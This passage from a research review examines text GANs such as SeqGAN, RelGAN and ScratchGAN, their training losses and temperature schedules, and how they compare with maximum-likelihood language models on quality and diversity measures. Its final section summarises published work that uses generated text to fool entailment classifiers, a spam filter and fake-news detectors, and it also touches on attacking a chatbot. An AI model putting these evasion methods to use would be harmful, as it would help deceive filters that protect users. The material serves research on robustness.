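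For the loss, they adopted a proposal that Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *The relativistic discriminator*, made for image GANs. The discriminator gives a score $C$, which can be any number, to a real text $x_r$ and to a generated text $x_f$. Training then depends only on the difference:

$$L_D = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(C(x_r) - C(x_f)\big)\right], \qquad L_G = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(C(x_f) - C(x_r)\big)\right]$$

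The sigmoid of $C(x_r) - C(x_f)$ estimates the probability that the real text is more realistic than the generated text. With scores of 1.5 and 0.5, this probability is 0.73, which gives a loss of 0.31 for the discriminator and 1.31 for the generator. Jolicoeur-Martineau argues that because half of the discriminator's examples are always generated, the real ones should look less real if the generated ones start to look more real. A standard GAN does not account for this, and once its discriminator classifies everything correctly, the real examples contribute almost nothing to its gradient.

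The RelGAN paper omits the minus sign from the discriminator's loss. This is probably a slip, since minimising the printed formula would teach the discriminator to prefer generated text. The paper also defines the generator's loss as the negative of the discriminator's, which differs from Jolicoeur-Martineau's definition. This difference would matter when the discriminator scores real text much higher than generated text. If the gap is 10, the gradient of the generator's loss with respect to the gap is about 0.00005 with the negated loss and almost 1 with Jolicoeur-Martineau's.

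The relativistic loss does not seem essential to RelGAN. Nie and colleagues chose it because it did better than the standard GAN loss and the hinge loss on synthetic data. On image captions, the relativistic and standard losses both outperformed the hinge loss.

### Why only the generator gets pre-training

RelGAN's generator trains with MLE for 150 epochs before the adversarial phase, compared with the 120 epochs that SeqGAN needed on political speeches, according to Balagopalan and colleagues. Nie and colleagues found this pretraining necessary for good convergence. They don't explain why they leave the discriminator untrained, but it probably doesn't need pretraining because it gets five updates for every generator update, and they observed that discriminators in earlier GANs beat the generator too quickly. SeqGAN's discriminator does need pretraining because it has to provide usable rewards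 from the first adversarial update of the generator.

Nie and colleagues also tried RelGAN without any MLE, on the image captions:

| Loss, without pre-training | BLEU-2 | NLL-gen |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GAN | 0.590 | 2.259 |
| Relativistic | 0.460 | 3.065 |
| WGAN-GP | 0.330 | 4.063 |
| Hinge | No valid result | No valid result |
| Untrained generator | 0.041 | 8.355 |

WGAN-GP is a GAN loss that limits how steeply the discriminator's score can change. Even the best of these runs falls well short of an LSTM trained only with MLE, which scores 0.731 and 0.718. A RelGAN generator can learn something from scratch through the adversarial signal, but far less than through ordinary language modelling.

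By contrast, Nie and colleagues say, reinforcement-learning GANs such as SeqGAN make no progress from their initial state without pre-training. The later paper *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) weakens this contrast because it used REINFORCE without MLE. Its reviewers at NeurIPS (2019) credited it with the first decent text GAN trained this way, but said it offered no convincing argument for preferring a GAN to MLE.

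### The cost of a blend that is too soft or too sharp

At a high inverse temperature, the blend is almost a real token, but the gradient is erratic. In the example, at $\beta = 100$, the weight of *open* is almost exactly 1, and its derivative with respect to its own logit is about $10^{-11}$. If the noise had brought the sum for *shut* to within 0.001 of the sum for *open*, the derivative would have been about 25. Most draws contribute almost nothing to the gradient, while a few near-ties contribute very large values. The average over many draws is close to the correct value of 0.22, but a single update uses only a few draws.

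Nie and colleagues give the variance of this derivative as proportional to $\beta^2$. For two tokens and large $\beta$, the variance still grows without limit, but roughly in proportion to $\beta$ rather than $\beta^2$, because near-ties become rarer as their effect increases.

At a low inverse temperature, the gradient is steady but misleading. The discriminator trains on real texts made of whole tokens and generated texts made of blends, so it can recognise a generated text by its form alone. The generator can hide this difference only by making its blends sharper. Ignoring the noise, to give one token a weight of 0.95 against a single rival, the generator needs a logit lead of about 3 at $\beta = 1$, but only 0.03 at $\beta = 100$. With a lead of 3, it also picks that token about 95 per cent of the time when it writes real text, so its output loses variety.

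This is essentially Nie and colleagues' explanation of why a low $\beta$ favours quality over diversity. In *Language GANs Falling Short*, Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) make a related argument about the ordinary sampling temperature: a model trained at a high temperature can adapt by becoming more certain, which makes its output less diverse once the temperature returns to normal. The same trade-off appears outside text generation. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) reports that, in a test on simulations of interacting agents, gradient estimates at $\tau = 1$ were tightly clustered, but their average moved further from the true gradient as the simulation went on.

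RelGAN starts with soft blends and sharpens them during the adversarial phase. At iteration $n$ of $N$,

$$\beta_n = \beta_{\max}^{\,n/N}$$

With $N = 5{,}000$ and a maximum of 100, $\beta$ starts at 1, reaches 10 halfway through and ends at 100. With a maximum of 1,000, it reaches 32 halfway through. Nie and colleagues describe the early phase as exploitation, in which the generator improves quality, and the later phase as exploration, in which it recovers variety. The maximum determines how soon the generator moves from the first phase to the second. Jang and colleagues had also recommended starting with soft blends and sharpening them, but their aim was to control gradient variance.

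Results on image captions follow the predicted pattern. The ranges are those reported over six runs with different random seeds:

| Maximum $\beta$ | BLEU-4 (higher is better) | NLL-gen (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.659 ± 0.243 | 1.454 ± 0.121 |
| 10 | 0.604 ± 0.060 | 1.084 ± 0.061 |
| 1,000 | 0.455 ± 0.023 | 0.655 ± 0.048 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.390 ± 0.019 | 0.547 ± 0.032 |

With a maximum $\beta$ of 1, the generator collapsed severely and the runs differed widely. With a maximum of ten million, Nie and colleagues found that adversarial training barely improved quality. Diversity was good, but this may be because the generator stayed close to what it learned from MLE, rather than because it explored. At that setting, $\beta$ exceeds 100 for more than 70 per cent of the iterations, and the gradients may be mostly useless during that time. Chen and colleagues, who tested a sub-sequence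 discriminator on both RelGAN and SeqGAN, found the same trade-off in RelGAN, with no maximum beating another on both quality and diversity. Their modified discriminator improved both at a maximum of 10.

The trade-off also appears within a single run. With a maximum $\beta$ of 1,000, BLEU and NLL-gen both rose for about 800 iterations and then both fell, so quality improved and diversity declined until the trend reversed. Nie and colleagues suggest that the reversal happened because the discriminator gradually learned to recognise repetitive output. But $\beta$ had also tripled by then, and they report no run with $\beta$ fixed at a higher value to separate the two explanations.

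### What each part contributes

To test the relational memory, Nie and colleagues replaced it with an LSTM of 32 units, the size earlier text GANs had used, and then with one of 512 units, which matched the relational memory's total size. BLEU on image captions was consistently lower with either LSTM. Since even the larger LSTM scored lower, memory size alone does not explain the relational memory's advantage. But the relational memory has several components, so the test does not show whether the attention mechanism specifically is responsible. Santoro and colleagues also decline to say which of their design choices causes the improvement.

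The RelGAN paper tests the relaxation by keeping the relational memory and training the generator with plain REINFORCE instead. BLEU stopped improving once MLE pre-training ended, and the variance of the gradients was too large for useful updates. The comparison favours the relaxation because REINFORCE had neither a baseline nor rollouts and ran with settings chosen for the relaxation. It shows that plain REINFORCE can't simply replace the relaxation in RelGAN, but it doesn't test RelGAN against a well-tuned SeqGAN.

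Jang and colleagues had already found a similar advantage on a much smaller problem. Their models of handwritten digits contained 20 random choices with 10 options each, whereas a caption generator chooses among 4,682 words at every position. The test loss was 101.5 with the relaxation and 110.6 with REINFORCE.

Nie and colleagues compared a discriminator that uses 64 one-dimensional embeddings with one that uses a single 64-dimensional embedding. BLEU on captions was consistently higher with 64 embeddings, and quality on synthetic data tended to improve as the number of embeddings increased from 1 to 64. Diversity hardly changed. They kept the total embedding length constant so that both discriminators would be equally expressive, but the shared classifier's filters shrink along with the embeddings. Under the published settings, the filters have $300 \times (3+4+5) = 3{,}600$ weights with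 64 embeddings and 230,400 with one. The benefit may therefore come partly from a weaker discriminator, which the generator can fool more easily.

The adversarial phase improved RelGAN's BLEU scores, but the relational memory probably accounts for the gain in diversity. The REINFORCE version did not change after pre-training, so it shows roughly what the memory achieves with MLE alone, and the full RelGAN rose above that level on BLEU. On synthetic data, the best NLL-gen was 4.2 at the end of MLE and 4.4 with adversarial training, even at high maximum values of $\beta$. On captions, the best NLL-gen came from the setting in which the adversarial phase changed quality least.

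BLEU can rise without the whole distribution getting closer to real text. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *The Detection of Distributional Discrepancy for Text Generation*, tested this with a discriminator that took no part in training the generator. After MLE alone, such a discriminator could tell RelGAN's captions from real ones 82 per cent of the time. They then trained a new discriminator at successive stages of the adversarial phase, and the gap it detected did not shrink. This discriminator can miss differences, as the GAN's own can, but the results give no sign that the adversarial phase corrected MLE's errors.

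### How RelGAN compares with SeqGAN

RelGAN samples much less text than SeqGAN. It writes each text once and scores its 64 representations with a small classifier, without the rollouts that make SeqGAN sample so much for long texts. But RelGAN has to store a weight for every word in the vocabulary at every position, which comes to about 173,000 numbers for the longest caption, compared with 37 tokens for SeqGAN.

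RelGAN's discriminator receives the blend, but the generator continues from the token actually drawn. The gradient for a position therefore shows how the score would change if that token shifted slightly and all the others stayed the same. It does not reflect that a different word might have led to a better continuation. SeqGAN's rollouts do measure this, but with a lot of noise.

RelGAN appears less sensitive to its settings, at least after pre-training. It worked with two optimisers and two of three losses, and at a maximum $\beta$ of 1,000 the six runs gave similar scores. *Meta-CoTGAN* likewise states that GANs without reinforcement learning have less noisy gradients and often train more stably, but that GANs with and without reinforcement learning both lose diversity when they switch from MLE to adversarial training. Caccia and colleagues found that most official implementations of reinforcement-learning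 GANs were prone to extreme mode collapse, and they ran 300 trials per data set to tune their own version. None of these studies tuned the two designs equally, so the size of RelGAN's advantage is uncertain.

SeqGAN can use any score as its reward. Text benchmarks don't measure this advantage, but it matters for writing attacks. RelGAN needs a scorer that accepts blends of tokens and returns a gradient. A chatbot behind a web page accepts only actual text and returns only a reply, so it can't replace RelGAN's discriminator. To use RelGAN against the chatbot, an attacker would need access to its internals or a differentiable imitation of it. With an imitation, the generator would learn to write text that defeats the imitation, which may not defeat the chatbot.

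## Benchmark experiments: text quality and diversity

The papers that introduced SeqGAN and RelGAN both reported that their generators produced better text than an ordinary language model. Researchers who later retested SeqGAN mostly found no advantage, and they did not test RelGAN. Much of the disagreement is about diversity, which the original SeqGAN tests did not measure and later studies measured in several imperfect ways.

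### SeqGAN's original tests

Yu and colleagues started with synthetic data, where their oracle network gives an exact quality score. They generated 100,000 sequences with each trained model and computed NLL-oracle, for which lower is better. Random tokens scored 10.310, MLE 9.038 and SeqGAN 8.736. These scores are averages per token, so SeqGAN's improvement of 0.302 means that the oracle gave its typical token about 1.35 times the probability of MLE's. Scheduled sampling, a simpler remedy for exposure bias that increasingly feeds the model its own tokens during training, scored 8.985, and policy gradients with BLEU as the reward scored 8.946.

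A test with human judges compared SeqGAN with an MLE model, both trained on 16,394 Chinese quatrains of 20 characters each. Seventy experts on Chinese poetry read 60 poems, 20 from each model and 20 by human poets, and judged whether a person or a machine had written each one. They attributed 60 per cent of the real poems to a person, compared with 54 per cent of SeqGAN's and 42 per cent of the MLE model's. SeqGAN came close to the human poets, but the experts mistook 40 per cent of the real poems for machine work. With only 20 poems from each source, a few unusually good or bad ones could have shifted these percentages.

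SeqGAN's lead was smaller on paragraphs from Barack Obama's speeches, where it scored 0.427 on BLEU-4 and MLE scored 0.416. None of these tests measured diversity, so a program that had memorised twenty good poems could have done just as well with the judges.

### RelGAN's original tests

Nie and colleagues repeated the synthetic test with sequences of 20 and 40 tokens. The table below includes LeakGAN, the successor to SeqGAN that introduced the rank-based rewards.

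| NLL-oracle (lower is better) | MLE | SeqGAN | LeakGAN | RelGAN | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 9.038 | 8.736 | 7.038 | 6.680 | 5.750 |
| 40 tokens | 10.411 | 10.310 | 7.191 | 6.765 | 4.071 |

RelGAN closed 72 per cent of the gap between MLE and real data at 20 tokens and 58 per cent at 40, while SeqGAN closed 9 and 2 per cent. The RelGAN figures are averages over six runs, and the others come from earlier papers. The RelGAN runs used maximum inverse temperatures of 1 and 2, at the end of the range that favours quality over diversity, so RelGAN gained part of its lead by giving up diversity, which NLL-oracle does not measure.

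For the tests on real text, Nie and colleagues trained RelGAN on 10,000 image captions and on about 270,000 news sentences. For the news data, they also asked ten online workers to rate each of 100 sentences per model from 1 to 5 for grammar and sense.

| | Captions, BLEU-4 | Captions, NLL-gen | News, BLEU-4 | News, NLL-gen | News, human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE | 0.305 | 0.718 | 0.240 | 2.382 | 2.75 |
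| SeqGAN | 0.294 | 1.082 | 0.261 | 2.773 | 2.59 |
| LeakGAN | 0.355 | 0.679 | 0.437 | 2.356 | 3.01 |
| RelGAN, maximum $\beta$ of 100 | 0.502 | 0.756 | 0.501 | 2.482 | 3.41 |
| RelGAN, maximum $\beta$ of 1,000 | 0.455 | 0.655 | 0.435 | 2.285 | 3.29 |
| Real sentences | | | | | 4.45 |

On the captions, SeqGAN scores worse than plain MLE on both BLEU-4 and NLL-gen. Its BLEU-2 score is slightly higher, at 0.745 against 0.731, so its word pairs match real captions a little more often, but its four-word phrases match less often. On the news sentences, SeqGAN scores better than MLE on BLEU-4 but worse on NLL-gen, and the human raters preferred the MLE model.

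RelGAN did much better. With a maximum $\beta$ of 1,000, it beat MLE on every measure in the table. With a maximum of 100, it wrote better sentences than MLE but covered the real data slightly less well. Nie and colleagues noticed "man" and "kitchen" recurring in a sample of only fifteen captions at that setting. They describe RelGAN as consistently ahead of earlier models on BLEU for the news data. This is true at a maximum of 100, but at 1,000 LeakGAN is marginally better on BLEU-4 and BLEU-5.

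The MLE model in these comparisons is an LSTM, while RelGAN's generator has a relational memory, so the table does not isolate the effect of adversarial training.

### Why a quality score cannot reveal mode collapse

Complete mode collapse is easy to see because the generator keeps producing the same sentence. Partial collapse is harder to notice because the sentences may all differ even when whole subjects or constructions are missing. In both cases each sentence can be good on its own, so a measure that averages the scores of individual sentences can fail to detect the collapse. Human ratings have the same weakness when raters see one sentence at a time.

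*Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) points out that a collapsed generator that repeats one sentence from the reference texts gets a perfect BLEU score. Zhu, Lu and colleagues introduced self-BLEU to detect such repetition in *Texygen* (2018), a benchmarking platform for text generators.

Suppose the test set consists of three captions: "a cat sits on a mat", "a dog sits on a bench" and "two men ride in a boat". One generator produces the first caption three times. Another produces "a cat sits on a chair" and the second and third captions. The repetitive generator has a BLEU-2 of 1.00. The varied one averages 0.94 because "chair" is not in the test set. BLEU alone therefore ranks the repetitive generator first.

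For self-BLEU, the references are the generator's own other sentences. The repetitive generator scores 1.00 again, which is now the worst possible result. For the varied generator, "a cat sits on a chair" shares four of its six words and two of its five word pairs with the caption about the dog:

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{4}{6} \times \tfrac{2}{5}} \approx 0.52$$

The caption about the dog also scores 0.52, for the same reason. The caption about the boat shares no word pair with the others, so it scores 0. The average is 0.34, so self-BLEU clearly separates the two generators.

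In *Texygen*'s own tests, SeqGAN had a self-BLEU-4 of 0.670, compared with 0.583 for MLE. Higher self-BLEU means less diverse text, so SeqGAN's output was the less diverse, which is consistent with its poor NLL-gen on captions.

### What BLEU and self-BLEU miss

Self-BLEU detects repeated wording but not missing topics. *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* (Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly, 2018) simulated a partial collapse by drawing real sentences from only some of the topics in a collection and comparing them with a reference set that covered all of them. Neither BLEU nor self-BLEU registered the missing topics, so a generator that wrote varied sentences about a single topic could score well on both.

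BLEU is also a poor measure of whether a sentence makes sense. *Training language GANs from Scratch* shows this with a simple model that chooses each word from statistics about the four words before it. The model's news sentences were very poor, but they scored 20.67 on BLEU-5 (on a scale of 0 to 100), against 20.73 for real training sentences. Their self-BLEU-5 was slightly better than that of the real sentences, at 19.73 against 20.73.

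Scores above those of real text are also hard to interpret. Caccia and colleagues report a BLEU-4 of 0.34 for real training captions compared with the test captions. Their SeqGAN scores on these captions match those in the RelGAN paper, so the two papers probably use the same scale, which would put RelGAN's 0.502 far above real text. RelGAN presumably uses common phrases more than people do, but this doesn't necessarily make its sentences worse. When Caccia and colleagues tuned a language model until its BLEU matched that of real news sentences, its output lacked coherence. It produced consistently good sentences only when its BLEU-5 was twice that of the real ones.

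Self-BLEU values are also difficult to compare across papers because they depend on sample size. A larger sample tends to give a higher score, since each added sentence is another possible match. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* used 1,000 sentences and notes that *Texygen* does not make clear how many it used. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) points out that the running time grows with the square of the sample size, so large samples are slow to score.

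Semeniuta and colleagues proposed two measures that do react to missing topics. The reverse language-model score trains a new language model on the generated text and tests it on real text. If the generator never writes about football, the new model will find real sentences about football improbable. The Fréchet distance uses a separate network to turn each sentence into a vector, then compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the vectors for real and generated text:

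$$\text{FD} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

If each vector were a single number, the distance would be the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the real text had a standard deviation of 1, a generator with the right mean but a standard deviation of 0.2 would have a distance of 0.64. The distance therefore penalizes a loss of variety even when the mean is right.

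These measures have faults too. The Fréchet distance assumes that the vectors follow a normal distribution, and it changed less than BLEU did when Semeniuta and colleagues swapped words around. None of the measures they examined detects copying, so a program that printed random sentences from the training set would do very well on all of them.

### SeqGAN against a tuned language model

With these measures, Semeniuta and colleagues compared an LSTM language model with three versions of SeqGAN on 600,000 short English sentences. The versions differ in how they use the discriminator to score tokens. One gives the whole text a single score, another scores the text up to each token, and the third uses rollouts, as the original SeqGAN does. For each model, they tried 100 combinations of settings and retrained the best combination seven times, because GAN results vary a lot between runs and earlier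 papers had often reported only the best run.

| | Language model | SeqGAN, one score per text | SeqGAN, a score at every token | SeqGAN, rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 (higher is better) | 0.204 | 0.225 | 0.192 | 0.213 |
| Self-BLEU-4 (lower is better) | 0.210 | 0.226 | 0.207 | 0.217 |
| Fréchet distance (lower is better) | 0.273 | 0.316 | 0.364 | 0.348 |
| Reverse language-model score (lower is better) | 80.3 | 94.6 | 80.7 | 106.6 |
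| Human rating, 1 to 5 (higher is better) | 3.37 | 3.49 | 3.27 | 2.78 |

SeqGAN with rollouts beat the language model on BLEU, but human raters scored it more than half a point lower. The simplest SeqGAN got the best human rating, although its lead of 0.12 is smaller than the variation of 0.22 between its runs. It did worse on the reverse score, so any gain in quality came with a loss of coverage. Semeniuta and colleagues concluded that no GAN was convincingly better than the language model, which was itself not convincingly better than the simplest SeqGAN.

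The strongest evidence against adversarial training came from tuning. The Fréchet distances were best when the generator had the lowest learning rate after pre-training, which left the MLE model almost unchanged.

BLEU failed badly on another model in the same study, a GAN that passes continuous outputs to its discriminator. The GAN generated strings such as "young woman woman woman" and received a human rating of 1.4, but its BLEU-4 was 0.197, almost the same as the language model's. It used plain softmax outputs without the Gumbel noise, so its failure is weak evidence about RelGAN.

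### Comparing whole quality-diversity curves

A table cannot show which of two models is better when one writes better sentences and the other writes more varied ones. Caccia and colleagues solved this by adjusting the sampling temperature $\tau$, a number that divides every logit before the softmax. In the example with *open*, *shut* and *red*, the probability of *open* is 0.867 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.665 at 1 and 0.506 at 2. Raising the temperature therefore makes the text more varied but also adds errors. At a temperature of 0, a language model trained on news wrote the same sentence about a company's share price every time.

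Sampling from a model at a range of temperatures gives a curve of quality against diversity instead of a single point. If one model's curve is better than another's throughout, that model produces better text at any chosen level of diversity. The method takes little compute because the models don't need retraining.

The following scores on news sentences show why a single point is not enough:

| | BLEU-4 (higher is better) | Self-BLEU-4 (lower is better) |
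|---|---|---|
| Real training sentences | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| SeqGAN | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| LeakGAN | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| MLE, temperature 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

MLE at 0.8 beats LeakGAN on both measures. It has much higher quality than SeqGAN but less diversity, so ranking those two requires their full quality-diversity curves. Caccia and colleagues compared such curves and found that MLE gave a better trade-off than every GAN they tested on this data, both on BLEU with self-BLEU and on language-model scores like those of Semeniuta and colleagues. The MLE model received only a sixth as many tuning trials as their own GAN, a version of SeqGAN with several later improvements.

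Temperature also affects the early synthetic results. An MLE model that scored 9.40 on NLL-oracle (lower is better) at a temperature of 1 scored 5.50 at 0.4 and 4.58 at 0.001, compared with SeqGAN's published score of 8.74. The real data score 5.750, so at 0.4 the MLE model scores lower than the data it is trained to imitate, because it avoids the oracle's less probable sequences. At 0.001 it generates the same sequence repeatedly.

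Caccia and colleagues also tracked entropy during training and found that it fell sharply as soon as the adversarial phase began. GAN training may therefore work partly by lowering the temperature indirectly, much as REINFORCE with a constant reward made a translation model's output distribution more peaked. Controlling for temperature also matters when comparing attack generators, because a GAN's more convincing attacks are weak evidence for adversarial training if a language model could match them at a lower temperature.

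These results also weaken the original case for text GANs. If exposure bias were the main problem, MLE should do worst on long sentences, yet it still outperformed the GANs on news text, where sentences are long. Caccia and colleagues conclude that the difficulties of GAN training do more harm than exposure bias. *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* (2019) independently found that MLE did best on measures combining quality and diversity.

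### Does adversarial training improve the model's probabilities?

Tevet, Habib and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Text GANs as Language Models*, instead measured how well a GAN predicts real text. Their score is bits per character, the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability given to the correct next character, and lower is better. Some GANs output only tokens, not probabilities. To estimate the probabilities, the researchers gave the generator the beginning of a real text, had it produce the next character 2,000 times, and used each character's share of the results as its probability. SeqGAN provides its probabilities directly, so they could also compute its exact score.

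On text from Wikipedia, SeqGAN scored 1.85 bits per character after MLE pre-training and 1.99 after full adversarial training (lower is better). Over a passage of 100 characters, the difference adds up to 14 bits, which makes the passage about 16,000 times less probable under the adversarially trained model. The score kept getting worse as adversarial training went on. The best language models of the time scored between 1.19 and 1.40, but those were different and stronger models, so comparing SeqGAN before and after adversarial training is more informative.

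Tevet and colleagues acknowledge that this test gives the generator real text as context at every step, which removes the exposure bias that GANs are supposed to correct. The result shows that adversarial training made SeqGAN worse at predicting real text, but not whether SeqGAN recovers better from its own mistakes.

A smaller experiment found almost no change from adversarial training. Shaheen, Wohlgenannt and colleagues (2020), in *Russian Natural Language Generation*, trained SeqGAN on 200,000 sentences of Russian news and evaluated the generator before and after its adversarial phase. Perplexity was 27.88 before and 27.93 after. A native speaker found 43 of 100 sentences grammatical before and 51 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance in samples this small. Of 10,000 generated sentences, more than 9,970 were unique both times, so the generator did not collapse into repetition.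 With only ten adversarial epochs, it probably stayed close to the MLE model.

### ScratchGAN and the case for text GANs

Likelihood is arguably an unfair test of text GANs, because MLE training minimises the quantity that NLL-gen, perplexity and bits per character measure. A GAN's discriminator penalises text that looks unreal, but does not penalise the generator for real text it never writes. This difference does not explain the results on BLEU, the Fréchet distance and human ratings, which neither method optimises directly.

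*Training language GANs from Scratch* makes a different objection. GANs that start from a pretrained language model and change it only slightly can hardly differ from it much, so comparisons between the two may reveal little about adversarial training itself. The system it presents, ScratchGAN, uses no MLE at all. Its discriminator is a recurrent network that scores the text after every token, which avoids rollouts, and the reward for token $t$ is

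$$r_t = 2D(\hat{x}_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}) - 1$$

The reward is 0.6 for a beginning that the discriminator rates as 80 per cent likely to be real, and −0.6 for one it rates as 20 per cent likely. Each token's update uses the sum of its own reward and later ones, with more distant rewards counting less. Very large batches, which reduce the noise in the gradient, brought the biggest single improvement. Restricting the discriminator to stop it from memorising the training data also helped considerably.

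ScratchGAN was far more stable than earlier text GANs. In 50 runs on news sentences with different random seeds, it never diverged or collapsed, and its Fréchet distance hardly varied. The best model reached a distance of 0.015, compared with 0.084 for SeqGAN without pre-training.

ScratchGAN did slightly better than an MLE model on the Fréchet distance, both on news and on a much larger collection of Wikipedia sentences, but MLE was more diverse on language-model scores. ScratchGAN's perplexity on the news data was 154, compared with 42 for MLE, so it typically gave the correct next word a probability almost four times lower. As a metric, perplexity favours MLE, but the Fréchet distance may favour ScratchGAN because the researchers used it to choose their best models. They say ScratchGAN trades local consistency for slightly better global consistency.

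ScratchGAN kept a small lead over MLE on the Fréchet distance across temperatures, so Caccia and colleagues overstate the result when they cite this work as confirmation that MLE beats GANs when the temperature varies.

### Where this leaves RelGAN

RelGAN is the best remaining candidate for a text GAN that improves on MLE. Semeniuta and colleagues admit that their search may have missed a well-behaved GAN, and RelGAN came out after their study. Its human ratings are harder to dismiss than its BLEU scores. On a five-point scale, raters scored RelGAN 0.66 points above the MLE model and SeqGAN below it.

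However, the MLE model in that comparison had no temperature adjustment. On news sentences, Caccia and colleagues' MLE model at a temperature of 0.8 reached a BLEU-4 of 0.51 and a BLEU-5 of 0.32, compared with RelGAN's best published scores of 0.501 and 0.319 on the same collection. The two studies evaluated somewhat differently, since SeqGAN's BLEU-4 is 0.18 in one and 0.261 in the other, but a plain LSTM with only its temperature changed seems to match most of RelGAN's advantage in BLEU. Whether it would also match RelGAN's diversity or human ratings is unknown.

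A fair test would separate the contribution of the adversarial phase from that of the architecture. It would involve training RelGAN's relational memory with MLE alone, sampling from it at many temperatures, and comparing the resulting curve with RelGAN's results at many values of the maximum $\beta$. Nie and colleagues did not run this test, and none of the re-evaluations described here included it.

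### The measurement problem since then

Text generators have remained hard to compare since the early GANs. *SOL* (2026), which proposes a new way to measure the gap between two collections of text, describes a similar problem with diffusion language models, which write by gradually refining a noisy or partly masked text instead of adding one token at a time. Computing their exact likelihood usually takes too much computation, so researchers report a perplexity based on a bound, which is never lower than the true value. If the bound is looser for one model than for another, the first can have a higher reported perplexity even if its true perplexity is no higher. Many recent generators have no valid bound at all, so they are in much the same position as the GANs whose probabilities Tevet and colleagues had to estimate by repeated sampling.

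## Attack experiments on text classifiers

Between 2017 and 2021, several research groups tested GAN-generated text against classifiers instead of only on text benchmarks. The GANs mostly made the attacks read better, while the attacks' ability to change predictions came almost entirely from using the target classifier's responses. Many of the published success rates are too high because they count some altered texts that the classifier correctly assigned to the new class.

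### Searching near a sentence

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, attacked textual entailment classifiers, which decide whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). The sentences came from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which contains 570,000 pairs written by people.

The text generator was an adversarially regularized autoencoder (ARAE). An encoder compresses a sentence into a code of 300 numbers, and a decoder turns the code back into a sentence. A GAN is trained only on the codes. Its generator turns 100 random numbers into a code, and its discriminator compares these codes with those of real sentences. The codes are continuous, so the discriminator's gradient reaches the GAN's generator without rewards or a Gumbel-Softmax relaxation. After training, nearby random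 inputs tend to produce similar sentences.

An extra network, the inverter $I$, finds the point that corresponds to a given hypothesis $x$. The search samples 100 points close to it, decodes them and sends the resulting sentences to the classifier $f$. If none of them changes the prediction, the search moves slightly further out and tries again. It thus approximates

$$x^* = G(z^*), \qquad z^* = \arg\min_{z} \lVert z - I(x) \rVert \;\; \text{such that} \;\; f(G(z)) \neq f(x)$$

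where $G$ stands for the generator and decoder together. The classifier returns only a label, and no network learns from it.

This attack has no ordinary success rate because the search continues until it succeeds. Zhao and colleagues instead measured how far the search had to go. The average distance was 0.12 for a classifier with 62 per cent accuracy, 0.14 for one with 70 per cent and 0.26 for one with 89 per cent. They also ran a pilot study with 20 sentence pairs and four responses per question. People judged 86 per cent of the sentences that fooled the 70 per cent classifier to be grammatical and 81 per cent to be similar to the original. For the most accurate classifier, the figures were 78 and 58 per cent.

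Sentences that differ this much from the original may need a different label. In one example labeled neutral, the premise is "The man walks among the large trees" and the hypothesis is "The man is lost in the woods". The search changed the hypothesis to "The man is lost in a bed", and the most accurate classifier changed its answer to "contradiction". That answer looks correct, since a man walking among trees is not in a bed. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes small changes preserve the class, and that larger changes sometimes alter it.

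They did not test the ARAE without its discriminator, which would have shown whether the sentences become less grammatical. They suggest that a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to decode random codes into plausible text without a discriminator, could replace the GAN.

### Rewarding a rewriter for fooling a spam filter

Wong used a spam filter's responses to train the generator, rewarding it for fooling the filter while staying similar to the original message. The generator was a sequence-to-sequence network, which reads one text and writes another, trained using REINFORCE with a baseline. The messages were emails from the Enron corporation, cut to 30 tokens. The filter used Naive Bayes, which adds up evidence from each word and ignores word order. It classified 96 per cent of the validation messages correctly.

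Wong reports no success rate, and most of her printed examples did not get past the filter. In one of them, rewriting raised the confidence in "not spam" from 0.00008 to 0.002. This 25-fold increase covers only about a third of the distance to the 0.5 threshold on the log-odds scale, on which Naive Bayes adds up evidence. With the two parts of the reward weighted equally, the increase added only 0.001 to the reward, so an equally small reduction from lost similarity could cancel it.

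Wong then trained on the 171 spam messages that the filter classified with the least confidence. The score of one printed output rose from 0.008 to 0.984, crossing the threshold, but the text was barely coherent. She alone judged whether the outputs read naturally and kept their meaning.

The generator also learned to exploit the filter's insensitivity to word order. It wrote strings of Enron business vocabulary that scored highly as "not spam" but bore no relation to the original message. The reward could favour such strings. In the run that put a weight of 0.95 on fooling the filter, a text that fooled it completely but had no similarity to the original would receive a reward of 0.95, while an exact copy that the filter classified as spam would receive 0.05. Every run ended in mode collapse within one to four epochs.

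Wong suggested adding a trainable discriminator, which her design lacks, to improve the quality of the text.

### Malicious comments and a RelGAN-style generator

In *MALCOM*, Le, Wang and Lee (2020) trained a generator with both a discriminator and a target classifier. Some fake-news detectors read both an article and the comments under it, and MALCOM generates a comment that makes such a detector give the label the attacker wants. The article does not change, so a false story remains false, which avoids the problem that weakens the entailment results.

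The generator follows RelGAN closely. It has a relational memory, starts with MLE and uses the Gumbel-Softmax relaxation, and its discriminator scores several representations of each comment. The loss is relativistic, but in Jolicoeur-Martineau's form instead of the negated form in the RelGAN paper. Unlike RelGAN, the generator also receives the article and a random vector as input, and two further losses guide it. One rewards comments that resemble the articles' headlines. The other comes from a fake-news detector $f$, which estimates the probability that article $x$ with comments $C$ is fake. If the attacker wants the label "real", this loss for a new comment $c$ is

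$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\log\big(1 - f(x, C \cup \{c\})\big)$$

A comment that lowers the estimate from 0.8 to 0.3 reduces the loss from 1.61 to 0.36. Computing the gradient of this loss requires the detector's parameters or a substitute detector.

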